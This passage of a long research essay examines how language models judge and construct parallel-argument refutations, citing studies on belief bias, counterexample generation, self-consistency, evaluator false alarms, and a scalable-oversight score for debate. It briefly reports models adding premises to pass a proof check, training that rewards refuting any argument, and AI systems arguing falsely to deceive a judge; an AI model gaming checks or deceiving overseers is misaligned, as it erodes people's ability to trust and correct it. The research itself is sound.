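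The results for the best models are easier to interpret because they made few mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B judged between 97.5 and 99.2 percent of the arguments correctly, even where validity and believability conflict. Poddar and colleagues also checked whether a model gave the same verdict on an ordinary argument and its nonsense version, which is close to testing whether it treats arguments of the same form alike. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99.2 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 75.6 percent. Llama 3.2 3B reached 92.1 percent, but largely by calling almost everything invalid, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a model recognises a shared structure.

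GPT-5 also comes close to perfect accuracy on syllogisms. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), researchers asked it whether sets of statements could all be true together. It answered correctly 99.6 percent of the time when the statements used ordinary words and 100 percent when long random symbols replaced them. But it gave a faulty explanation for roughly a tenth of its correct answers about random symbols. For a judge of parallel arguments, this is a more serious weakness than the 0.4 percent error rate, because a parallel is only useful to someone who can say what the two arguments have in common.

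### Whether reasoning step by step removes the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect, from 34.8 points to under 10 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 points to under 2 in Qwen3-14B, a model trained to reason at length. The reduction was statistically significant across all ten models. Poddar and colleagues found no such benefit, but their step-by-step prompt also required a response of exactly one word, which left most models no room to write any reasoning. The two results therefore do not conflict.

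Older and smaller models benefit less from step-by-step reasoning. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They multiplied each model's accuracy by one minus its belief bias, so 80 percent accuracy and a bias of 40 points would give a score of 48. Step-by-step reasoning raised this score from 51 to 82 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 52 to 70 for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 30 to 34 for Mistral-7B. Maraia and colleagues suggest that the same shortcuts that affect the answers can also affect the written steps. For example, a model can write a justification for an invalid argument because it believes the conclusion.

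Bertolazzi and colleagues found some evidence of where the bias comes from. They compared a model's internal state when it called arguments valid with its state when it called them invalid, and took the difference as a direction representing validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, from the model's verdicts on single statements. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Pushing a model's internal state along the truth direction often changed its verdict on whether an argument was valid. The researchers conjecture that models confuse the two properties because most valid arguments in their training texts also have true premises.

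The two directions remained about as similar when the models reasoned step by step, even though the content effect was much smaller. Written reasoning therefore seems to reduce the effect without removing the underlying confusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy, pushing the model's internal state away from judging truth and towards judging validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2 and left accuracy about the same.

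Another remedy is to remove the subject matter. Maraia and colleagues trained small networks to predict what a model's internal state would be if the argument about roses read "All X need Y" instead, and then shifted the model's actual state towards that prediction. All six models then scored above 95 in English on the study's measure, but the average in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu was 68.

Entrants in a 2026 competition at SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language processing, did something similar outside the model. They had to judge whether arguments were valid, regardless of plausibility. One sample argument reasons that not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, reduced each syllogism to its bare form, partly using a language model, and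 checked whether that form was among the 24 valid ones. Their system got a perfect combined score. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a small Qwen model with a strong content effect translates the argument into symbols and a theorem prover checks whether it is valid.

The competition's rankings are less informative than its methods. The organisers planned to divide accuracy by the content effect, so a system with 98 percent accuracy would score 98 if its content effect were 1 point and 49 if it were 2 points. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* criticises this formula because a few unlucky mistakes could halve the score of an excellent system, and adds that the data may not reliably distinguish a real content effect from noise.

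A judge can check a syllogism by looking up its form, because logicians have a complete list of the valid forms. No such list exists for arguments like Podhoretz's or the one Leach answered, so a judge has to compare two subjects directly. None of these studies measured belief bias in that task.

### What a biased judge does with a parallel

The figures for syllogisms still give an idea of how often the bias could affect a model's judgments. When Qwen2.5-32B answered at once, it accepted 32.5 percent of the invalid arguments with true conclusions, but only 2 percent of those with false conclusions. If we paired these arguments one to one, so that each plausible target had an absurd parallel with the same form, and the model judged every argument separately, it would accept the target and reject the parallel in at least 30 percent of the pairs. With step-by-step reasoning, the figure would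 be about 13 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and less than 1 percent for Qwen3-14B.

The same results suggest that parallels might help a biased judge. Qwen2.5-32B caught 98 percent of the invalid arguments when the conclusion was false and 67.5 percent when it was true. A critic who replaces roses with mice gives the same bad reasoning a false conclusion, which makes the judge much more likely to reject it. Whately observed that people who cannot explain a fallacy can often see it in a parallel, and belief bias may be part of the reason.

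The parallel tests the original argument only if the judge rejects it because of its reasoning. Someone who rejects the argument about mice merely because mice are not insects has learned nothing about the argument about roses. To find out why the judge rejected the parallel, one could ask where it goes wrong. The answer "Other things besides insects need oxygen" identifies a fault that the argument about roses shares, since other things besides flowers need water, while "Mice are mammals" disputes only the conclusion about mice.

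Both models in the table also wrongly rejected 39 percent of the valid arguments with false conclusions when they answered immediately, and still rejected about 7 percent when they reasoned step by step. A critic could exploit this to discredit a valid argument by building a parallel one with the same form and a false premise.

A judge who sees that two arguments share a fault may still be slow to give up a conclusion that seemed right. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise their conclusions when new information contradicts them, using problems about rules with exceptions. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, though extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. The problems did not involve judging validity, so they bear only indirectly on parallel arguments. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) examined a different bias and found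 that cues about where an argument came from biased people's judgements of fallacies more than language models' judgements.

A simple precaution would be to have the judge compare the reasoning before seeing either conclusion, so that there is no absurd conclusion to react to. For example, the judge could see only the premises "all flowers need water; roses need water" and "all insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen", then decide what follows from each pair and whether the answers should differ. This would work less well for the argument about water and heroin, because most readers can guess the conclusion from the premise.

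## Whether language models can produce a good parallel

Producing a parallel argument takes more than recognising one. Heidelberger first had to find the step that Podhoretz's argument depended on. He then needed a new subject for which the premise was at least as well supported and the conclusion was plainly false. Water meets both conditions, because every heroin addict drank it before trying heroin and it plainly doesn't lead to heroin. Few other subjects meet both. Perhaps nearly all heroin addicts had smoked tobacco first, but a defender of Podhoretz might well believe that tobacco leads to heroin. "Going to church leads to heroin" is absurd, but nobody has shown that nearly all addicts used to go to church.

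No published study seems to have measured how often language models produce a good parallel argument in ordinary language when asked for one. Such a study may exist but be hard to find, because the method has many names, including "parallel argumentation", "refutation by analogy" and "analogical counterargument".

*R-Debater* (2025) describes a system that writes debate speeches. One of its listed techniques, drawing an absurd consequence from the opponent's position, comes close to building a parallel argument. The paper's example is that if "the harder, the better" were true, even jumping off rooftops would be justified. That refutes the claim that harder things are always better, but not the narrower claim that harder exams teach students more.

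*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), a study of how to control several features of a model's writing at once, includes a prompt for arguing by reductio ad absurdum. The prompt tells the model to extend the opposing view "to its logical extreme", but doesn't tell it to keep the opponent's reasoning the same. Another prompt in the study asks for an exaggerated version of the opposing argument that is easier to refute, which is a deliberate straw man. A model that follows the reductio prompt carelessly could produce a similar straw man.

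The closest studies concern counterexamples to general claims, such as the number 2 for "all prime numbers are odd". Finding a counterexample is similar to finding a parallel, because both require a case where every step before the conclusion holds but the conclusion fails. However, a general claim states its conditions, whereas someone building a parallel has to work out which features of the target argument matter. These studies therefore test whether models can find and check a case, but not whether they can identify those features.

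### Breaking incorrect programs

In 2025 language models were poor at this search. For *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 incorrect programs submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest website. They gave models each problem and incorrect program, and asked for a permitted input on which the program gave a wrong answer. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start by assuming that the largest so far is 0. It works for most lists but answers 0 for a list containing only −3 and −5. The researchers could check each proposed input automatically by also running a correct program on it.

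The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke 8.9 percent of the programs when given a few worked examples. Its contest rating implied that it could solve about 49 percent of the same problems from scratch. It still broke only 9.3 percent when the researchers showed it a correct program, so the main obstacle was not a lack of the right solution.

The gap between 9 and 49 percent is partly due to how the researchers chose the programs. They favoured incorrect programs that had passed many tests and removed any that random inputs could break, which left programs that were unusually hard to break. They excluded only the easiest problems, so the problems were not unusually hard to solve.

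These scores are now out of date. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a similar task in *CodeHacker*, and DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8 percent of the programs and GPT-5-Mini 51.4 percent. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because *CodeHacker* used different programs, let the models run code and revise their attempts, and also counted inputs that made a program crash or run too long. A comparison within the study is more informative. DeepSeek V3.2 broke only 23.8 percent of the programs when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

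One of the older failures is relevant to parallel arguments whatever the success rate. In a further test, Sinha and colleagues had models write their own slow but simple solution to each problem and search for inputs on which its output differed from the incorrect program's. On average, 35 percent of the attempts ended with an input that the program handled correctly, usually because the model's own solution was wrong and made the program's right answer look like an error. A critic makes the same mistake by building a parallel whose conclusion seems absurd but is true.

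### Training models to find counterexamples

Mathematics allows stricter checks. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early collection of 1,216 university-level statements from textbooks of counterexamples. A model had to decide whether each statement was true, preferably using examples. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a small model, used examples in 65.9 percent of its answers, but only 18.9 percent of them closely matched the textbook's. Some of the others may also have been valid, since a false statement can have many counterexamples.

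*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes a way to train models on this task without collecting examples by hand. The researchers took theorems with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and deleted one condition from each. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" is true, but without "greater than 2" it is false, and 2 is the counterexample. Deleting conditions produced about 575,000 practice problems, though some have no counterexample because the theorem did not need the deleted condition. One model proposes a possible counterexample, and a second writes a Lean proof that it meets the remaining conditions and contradicts the conclusion.

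Any counterexample must violate the deleted condition, or the original theorem would apply to it. For instance, the number 2 violates the condition "greater than 2". The researchers therefore gave partial credit for proving that a proposed case violated the condition, even when the rest of the proof failed. On problems held back from training, this raised the first-attempt success rate from about 43 to 49 percent.

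They also tested the trained models on 1,058 problems that they had translated into Lean from the 2025 textbook collection. The models solved 222 at the first attempt, compared with 127 for the best existing system. With nine attempts each, the models solved 302 and the existing system solved 224. The researchers give counts instead of percentages because the collection contains inaccuracies. During training, the model writing the proof sometimes ignored the proposed case, so the model that proposed it could get credit for a case that did not work.

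Training a model only on false statements can also lead it to reject true ones. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,000 counterexamples to false statements, then tested it on 347 true theorems. When the prompt asked for a counterexample but allowed the answer that there was none, the model recognised 27 percent of the theorems as true before training and 0 percent afterwards. When asked directly whether each theorem was true, the trained model called 70 percent false. The untrained model called 2.6 percent false, although it often ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

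In one case the theorem said that a sequence of continuous functions has a continuous limit if it converges in a certain strong sense. The trained model offered a famous counterexample to a similar statement, the functions *x*, *x*<sup>2</sup>, *x*<sup>3</sup> and so on, between 0 and 1. Their limit jumps from 0 to 1 at the right-hand end, but they don't converge in the required sense.

Zouak and colleagues fixed the fault with a second stage of training, in which a program checked each counterexample. They compared two reward schemes, and the table gives average results over four training runs.

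| Reward in the second stage | False statements refuted | True theorems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Only for contradicting the conclusion | 46% | 66% |
| Partial credit for meeting some conditions | 49% | 33% |

The two schemes were about equally good at producing counterexamples, and six commercial models from DeepSeek and Google scored between 42 and 58 percent on the same problems. But under partial credit, a failed attempt earned more than the answer "there is no counterexample", so the model kept trying to produce one. Li and colleagues found that partial credit helped, though they measured success on problems that called for a counterexample, so their results would not show this side effect.

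The same could happen to a model trained to write parallel arguments if every target argument in its training data were faulty. It would learn to write an apparent refutation of any argument, including a good one. The remedy would be to include good arguments and reward the model for answering that it found no fair parallel. Zouak and colleagues trained only small models, so their results don't show how strongly a large one would be affected.

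### Counterexamples to careless wording

By 2026 AI systems had disproved some long-standing conjectures, including the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Famous successes are weak evidence of typical performance, so Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. Three OpenAI models tried in turn to prove or refute them, each working only on those the previous model had left unresolved.

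| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84 percent of these proposals. No expert checked them, and a copy may miss the same errors as the original, so these figures don't show how many problems the models solved.

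The fresh copies also judged the originality of the accepted counterexamples. They rated about 60 percent of those from the first two models as standard examples that a specialist would try early. Five of the six from GPT-6 Astra Pro required a less obvious choice. A parallel argument does not need to be original, since it can use subjects as familiar as water and Bigfoot.

More seriously, a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two models seemed to exploit a badly stated conjecture, although the prompts included an instruction to read each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. One refuted a conjecture with a graph consisting of a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". Another used the trivial group, which has only one element. Some answers also suggested amendments that would rescue the conjecture, and Jenne and colleagues suspect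 that the conjectures' authors had meant the amended versions.

This kind of counterexample can still help an author who wants to correct the wording, but in a dispute it encourages parallels that miss the point. Suppose someone argues that exercise is good for people, so Ann should exercise more. A critic replies that, by the same reasoning, a man with a broken leg should go running. The author obviously meant people who are well enough to exercise, and the parallel shows only that the author did not say so. Sinnott-Armstrong and Fogelin would call this refutation shallow, because a minor change to the argument avoids it.

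### Whether models accept their own examples

A model could write several parallels, check them and discard the bad ones. This helps only if it applies the same standard when it checks as when it writes, and applies it correctly. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models apply the same standard. They would ask a model for, say, an example of the sunk cost fallacy, then ask the same model whether that text was a valid example. They ran twelve similar tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 491 concepts. The table gives the average results of four tests.

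| What the model had to write | How often it agreed that it had done so |
|---|---|
| An example of a concept | 94% |
| A non-example, which does not fit the concept | 83% |
| A correct answer with a wrong explanation | 79% |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% |

Individual models' results varied widely around these averages. GPT-5 classified 96 percent of its own non-examples as non-examples, while Mistral Large did so for only about 28 percent of its own.

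Incomplete reasoning is the most relevant test for parallel arguments, because checking one often means noticing something missing, such as support for a premise. On this test, the models agreed with themselves slightly less often than chance. This does not show whether the writing or the checking went wrong, since a model may have failed to leave out anything important, or left a gap and then overlooked it.

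The same uncertainty would affect a model that rejected its own parallel. Suppose it writes the water argument, then rejects it on the grounds that the premise about water has less support than the one about marijuana. That objection is wrong, and the model has discarded a good parallel. If it had written the argument about going to church, the same objection would be right. The disagreement shows only that the model's two judgements conflict, so someone still has to examine the premises.

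A model's approval of its own parallels does not show that they are good either. In the tests in the table, agreeing meant answering "yes", so a model that approved of everything would get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this tendency from real consistency needs more work. If 30 of a model's 100 parallels are bad and it approves 94 percent of them regardless of quality, it keeps 94 parallels, of which about 28 are bad, so the proportion of bad ones has not changed. One precaution is to ask separately whether each parallel is good and whether it is faulty, because a model that answers "yes" to both questions is not judging the parallel.

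Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that models that gave more consistent answers tended to repeat more medical mistakes that doctors had identified. However, a model's consistency on a particular medical concept did not predict its mistakes about that concept. The association between models also became much weaker when the test of incomplete reasoning was left out. The finding is a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy, but with so few models, it is not strong evidence that consistency is harmful.

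### A good parallel and a tempting bad one

Suppose a survey finds that people who drink diet soda weigh more on average than people of the same age who don't. Someone concludes that diet soda makes people gain weight. Here are two possible replies.

| | Target | Good parallel | Bad parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Among people of the same age, those who drink diet soda weigh more than those who don't. | Among people of the same age, those who walk on crutches have more broken legs than those who don't. | People who can tie their shoelaces weigh more than people who can't. |
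| Conclusion | So diet soda makes people gain weight. | So crutches break people's legs. | So learning to tie shoelaces makes people gain weight. |

The target argument depends on inferring that because users of something differ from non-users, using it caused the difference. The argument about crutches makes the same inference. Its premise is at least as well supported as the survey's finding, and it is easy to see that its conclusion is false, because people break their legs before they get crutches. It also suggests that people may choose diet soda because they are already heavy, which the target overlooked. The defender now needs evidence about whether the soda or the weight came first, such as a study that follows people's weight after they start drinking diet soda.

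The argument about shoelaces is a faulty parallel because it leaves out "of the same age", even though its premise is true, its conclusion is absurd and it stays on the subject of weight. Many people who can't tie their shoelaces are small children, so age explains the difference in weight, and the survey had already ruled out that explanation. If the critic puts the missing words back, the premise loses its support, because nobody has shown that people who can tie their shoelaces are heavier than others of the same age. The critic has deleted a condition from the target and refuted what remained, as Li and colleagues did with their theorems.

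## How to measure how often the test is wrong

It takes some care to see why the crutches argument is a fair test of the diet soda argument and the shoelaces argument is not. Anyone who relies on parallels needs to know how often they lead people to miss a bad argument or wrongly reject a good one. To count both kinds of mistake, researchers would have to run the test on many arguments whose quality they already know. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

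The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method, though researchers have built or measured several of its parts separately.

1. Reconstruct the target argument by writing out its premises, including unstated ones, and its conclusion.
2. Mark the step that carries the argument, without which the premises would give no reason to accept the conclusion.
3. Swap the subject and keep the marked step.
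4. Ask a blind rater whether the two arguments match. The rater does not know which one is the target or what experts think of it.
5. Check that the parallel's premises have equal support.
6. Check that the parallel's conclusion is false.
7. Give a verdict: either the marked step is faulty, or the procedure found no fault.

Scoring each step separately would show which steps led to a wrong verdict. Small error rates also add up. If each of the first six steps were done correctly 95 percent of the time, and mistakes were independent, all six would be done correctly only about 74 percent of the time. Real mistakes are probably not independent, so researchers would have to score the final verdict as well.

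### The release test and the lock

Suppose a developer argues, "The system passed every test we ran, so it is safe to release." The unstated premise is that a system is safe to release if it passes every test its developers run. The argument relies on inferring "nothing will go wrong" from "nothing went wrong in the cases we tried." A parallel argument replaces the tests with keys and a failure with a lock opening: "None of the ten keys we tried opened the lock, so no key opens it."

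If "safe" means that no use will cause a serious failure, the rater should accept the match. Both premises are records of trials, so they can have equal support. The parallel's conclusion is false if, for example, the owner opens the lock with her own key every morning. The verdict is that passing those tests does not establish that the system is safe, although it may be.

The verdict can change if the tests covered every intended use.

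| What the developer argues | Matching parallel | Is the parallel's conclusion false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passed every test we ran, so it is safe to release. | None of the ten keys we tried opened the lock, so no key opens it. | Yes | Faulty step |
| It passed tests of every intended use, so it is safe for its intended uses. | We tried every key on this ring and none opened the lock, so no key on this ring opens it. | No | No fault found |
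| It passed tests of every intended use, so it is safe however people use it. | We tried every key on this ring and none opened the lock, so no key anywhere opens it. | Yes | Faulty step |

The middle argument still needs a true premise. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testing a use once may not be enough.

The developer could also reply that "safe" only means that failures will be rare. The parallel's conclusion then becomes "hardly any key opens the lock", which is true of most locks, so the parallel no longer refutes the argument. But ten tests are still too few. A system that fails in one use out of every hundred would pass all ten randomly chosen tests about 90 percent of the time. A critic needs this calculation to make the objection, because the parallel with the lock doesn't show the problem.

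### Reconstructing the argument

Most arguments leave a premise unstated. Feng and Hunter's *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gives the example of arguing that you should take an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. The missing premise is that if the forecast predicts rain, you should take an umbrella. Language models often fill such gaps without stating the missing premise. In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found many cases in which a model judged that a conclusion followed, but a solver, a program that checks logical consequences, found that it did not, because the linking assumption was unstated.

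*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed system for this step. A language model lists the premises and conclusion and translates them into logic. A solver then checks whether the conclusion follows, and a model judges whether the reconstruction is faithful to the original text. If either check fails, the system tries again. Across 3,175 arguments, an average of about 41 percent of the premises in a reconstruction were implicit. A human expert approved 99.0 percent of a sample of translations into logic and 89.2 percent of a sample of judgements about which of two reconstructions was more faithful.

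To make a non-deductive argument valid, the system adds the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." In the developer's argument, this premise is "If the system passed every test we ran, it is safe to release." The solver will now accept the argument, but it would accept any argument repaired this way, so its acceptance is no evidence that the argument is good. The parallel about keys tests the added premise.

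An unfaithful reconstruction can cause a false alarm. Ryu and colleagues give an example in which "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "All medicines reduce cold symptoms." A critic could easily refute the second claim by mentioning eye drops, but the author never made it.

A solver cannot detect such errors, because it checks only what follows from the translation. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, describe a case in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. They found no systematic cheating when models wrote the translation and the proof together. But when GPT-5 had to prove a conclusion from a translation it had already written, it added new premises in 107 of 909 runs. Another model classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 the added premise was the conclusion itself. In the proposed procedure, that mistake would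 hide a bad argument, because the parallel would contain its own absurd conclusion as a premise and so fail the check for equal support.

Whoever reconstructs an argument should also not know whether it is good. Ryu and colleagues' system looks for fallacies first and uses the result to decide how to reconstruct the argument. This is reasonable for teaching but would bias a measurement. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), the model was told whether a premise supported or contradicted a claim before it wrote the missing steps. Even with this help, the solver correctly classified at most 55.5 percent of 420 pairs of statements as supporting, contradicting or unrelated. Without the added steps it classified 42.6 percent correctly, and guessing would give about 33 percent.

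### Marking the step and checking the match

In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), language models label the relation an argument depends on, "such that its removal would leave the claim unestablished". This is close to marking the argument's essential step, but the labels name a type of relation, such as analogy, and a critic needs to know which particular inference to copy.

A program can do part of the matching. Feng and Hunter call two logical formulas isomorphic if they combine their basic statements with "and", "or" and "not" in the same way, even if the statements themselves differ. But the arguments about Joe's fame and Sherlock Holmes also match in form, so someone who understands the subjects still has to compare the arguments.

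Researchers would have to test this rater on bad matches as well as good ones. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), two small models judging translations of sentences into logic accepted 97.8 and 96.2 percent of the correct translations, but rejected only 4.8 and 10.5 percent of the incorrect ones. Averaging the two rates for each model gives 51 and 53 percent, barely better than the 50 percent that a program would get by accepting everything. Small models that judge more accurately can also be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60 to 65 percent of the top three judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. Tempting mismatches like the shoelace argument should therefore make up a large part of the rater's test.

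Two raters should judge each pair independently, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), two people rated reconstructed arguments from 1 to 3. Their ratings of how the premises worked together averaged 2.85, and they agreed 80 percent of the time. If they gave only 2s and 3s, two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 75 percent of the time. Their 95 percent agreement on implicit premises is more impressive, because the average there was nearly the same, at 2.86.

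No existing dataset seems to test whether raters can tell if a parallel's premise has as much evidence behind it as the target's. Researchers could build one by writing parallels in pairs, such as the water argument and a version about going to church, and asking raters which premise matches the target's in support. The check on the parallel's conclusion is easier to score if researchers choose subjects they can look up.

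### Arguments with known faults

To score the verdicts, researchers need arguments in which experts have marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields. Some solutions are correct, and experts have described or located the errors in the others.

Many of these errors would be unsuitable for testing the use of parallel arguments. If a doctor's argument fails because the drug dose is wrong, a parallel argument about another subject won't reveal the mistake. Researchers would have to select solutions that fail because of a faulty inference that could also occur in arguments about other subjects.

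Recchia and colleagues also found that recognizing a flawed argument and finding its flaw are different abilities. On the science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the first error. The hardest task used arguments that correctly judged a computer program right or wrong but gave a faulty explanation. The best model identified the fault in 40 percent of these, and human experts matched the reference explanation in only 26 percent, so the task may be partly ambiguous. Today's models are stronger than those in the study, but the two abilities still need separate scores. A verdict of "faulty" on the developer's argument should count as correct only if it identifies the step from the tested cases to all cases.

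### Why good arguments must be included

A procedure that called every argument bad would catch every bad argument. To detect this problem, researchers also need to test the procedure on controls, which are good arguments it should not reject. The best controls differ from the bad arguments only in lacking their flaws.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built such controls for a simpler task. They asked language models to judge answers that cited technical standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. Each faulty answer had a twin that cited the same standard but concerned a date before it was replaced, when the citation was still correct. In a pilot, one model flagged almost every old citation, whatever date the answer concerned. It would have caught nearly all the faults, but its flags on the correct twins showed that it was not comparing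 dates. Shah and colleagues also counted a fault as caught only if the model gave the right reason.

The first two arguments in the table about locks could be such a pair. A procedure that flags both may be reacting to the subject of software testing, or to the phrase "it passed", rather than to the missing cases.

Controls should also use the same type of reasoning as the bad arguments. "My dentist says I need a filling, so I probably do" is a good argument from expert opinion, while "My dentist says the bank will fail, so it probably will" is a bad one. A program that flagged every appeal to an expert would get a perfect score on a collection of only bad ones. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) makes this criticism of existing tests in its title. In that study, a language model repaired fallacious arguments and also wrote valid arguments on the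 same topics using a different type of reasoning.

Finally, someone has to check that the controls are good, because a bad argument can still reach a true conclusion. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic that did not know which answers were correct rejected the reasoning in 181 of 195 solutions with correct answers. Some of these rejections may have been too strict, since about 12 percent of the critic's refutations depended on facts that the text did not settle. But human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked on solutions with correct answers. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models criticise flawed questions, also found defects in items that its source had labelled correct, and kept an item as a control only if two validators approved it.

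### How many of the flags are right

How far we can trust a flag depends on both error rates and on how common bad arguments are. Suppose the procedure flags 80 percent of bad arguments and 15 percent of good ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 arguments.

| Bad arguments in 1,000 | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged arguments that are bad |
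|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 105 | 70% | 9% |
| 50 | 40 | about 143 | 22% | 1% |

The procedure is equally accurate in both rows. But in the second row there are 950 good arguments, and 15 percent of them outnumber all the bad ones. To make half of its flags right in that case, the procedure would need a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent. (The earlier calculation about shared faults answered a different question, how much to infer once a parallel has turned out to be faulty.)

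*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes a similar case at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company used language models to look for failures such as factual errors and unsafe advice. On a set of test cases, only 24 of the models' 4,002 flags, or 0.6 percent, were right. The company then chose a suitable model for each type of failure, told the models to flag only clear failures, and often required several runs to agree. After that, 43 of 88 flags were right. The models still caught all 570 failures in a separate set, but the team had written those to be unmistakable, so the models may have missed subtler ones.

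Requiring agreement could help with parallels too. Suppose the procedure flagged an argument only when two separately built parallels both refuted it. If errors in the two parallels were independent, the procedure would catch 64 percent of bad arguments and flag 2.25 percent of good ones. With 50 bad arguments in 1,000, it would flag 32 bad and about 21 good ones, so 60 percent of the flagged arguments would be bad. The gain would be smaller if the same model built both parallels and got the target argument wrong in the same way each time.

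Whether this is worth the extra misses depends on how much harm they do. Missing a fault in an argument for releasing a dangerous system could do far more harm than taking an unnecessary second look at a good argument. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) allows for this by counting the most harmful missed errors separately.

The number of controls matters as well. A procedure that raises no false alarms on 20 good arguments may still raise them on others. If its true false-alarm rate were 14 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of raising none in 20. Concluding that it never raises them would repeat the developer's mistake about the ten tests. To rule out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, its makers would need to see no false alarms on about 300 good arguments.

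### Whether the test favours true answers

A procedure for supervising AI systems should also make it more rewarding for a system to argue for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure of this, the agent score difference. Researchers run a procedure twice on the same question, once with an AI system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, the judge reports how probable the answer is that the system defended. If these probabilities are *p*<sub>true</sub> and *p*<sub>false</sub>, the agent score difference is

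log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>.

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. A difference of zero means that the system gains nothing by defending the truth. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

The judge's accuracy can't replace the agent score difference. Imagine a judge who believes whatever the system says. If the system chooses to defend the right answer 90 percent of the time, the judge is right 90 percent of the time. But the judge would have believed a lie just as readily, so the score difference is zero.

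Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a variant of the formula that simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the judge working alone scored 1.24. Having the judge question a single adviser scored only 0.28 to 0.37, which suggests that the adviser could often persuade the judge to accept a false answer. None of these procedures required a parallel argument, but researchers could run one of the procedures with and without the parallel test and compare the scores. The figures below are invented.

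| | *p*<sub>true</sub> | *p*<sub>false</sub> | Logarithmic score | Twice the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the test | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| The test makes the judge doubt everything | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| The test mostly exposes false answers | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the test halves the judge's belief in both answers. This leaves the logarithmic score unchanged but halves the other score, so researchers should choose the formula before seeing the results. They would also be relying on models told to argue for a false answer, and a system trying to deceive the judge might argue differently.

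The agent score difference measures the judge's belief in answers, not the quality of arguments. If a system defends a true answer with a bad argument, a parallel that correctly refutes the argument may lower the judge's belief in the answer, which lowers the score. Researchers would still need the expert-marked arguments to tell this case from a false alarm.

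## What a parallel argument can add to debate between AI systems

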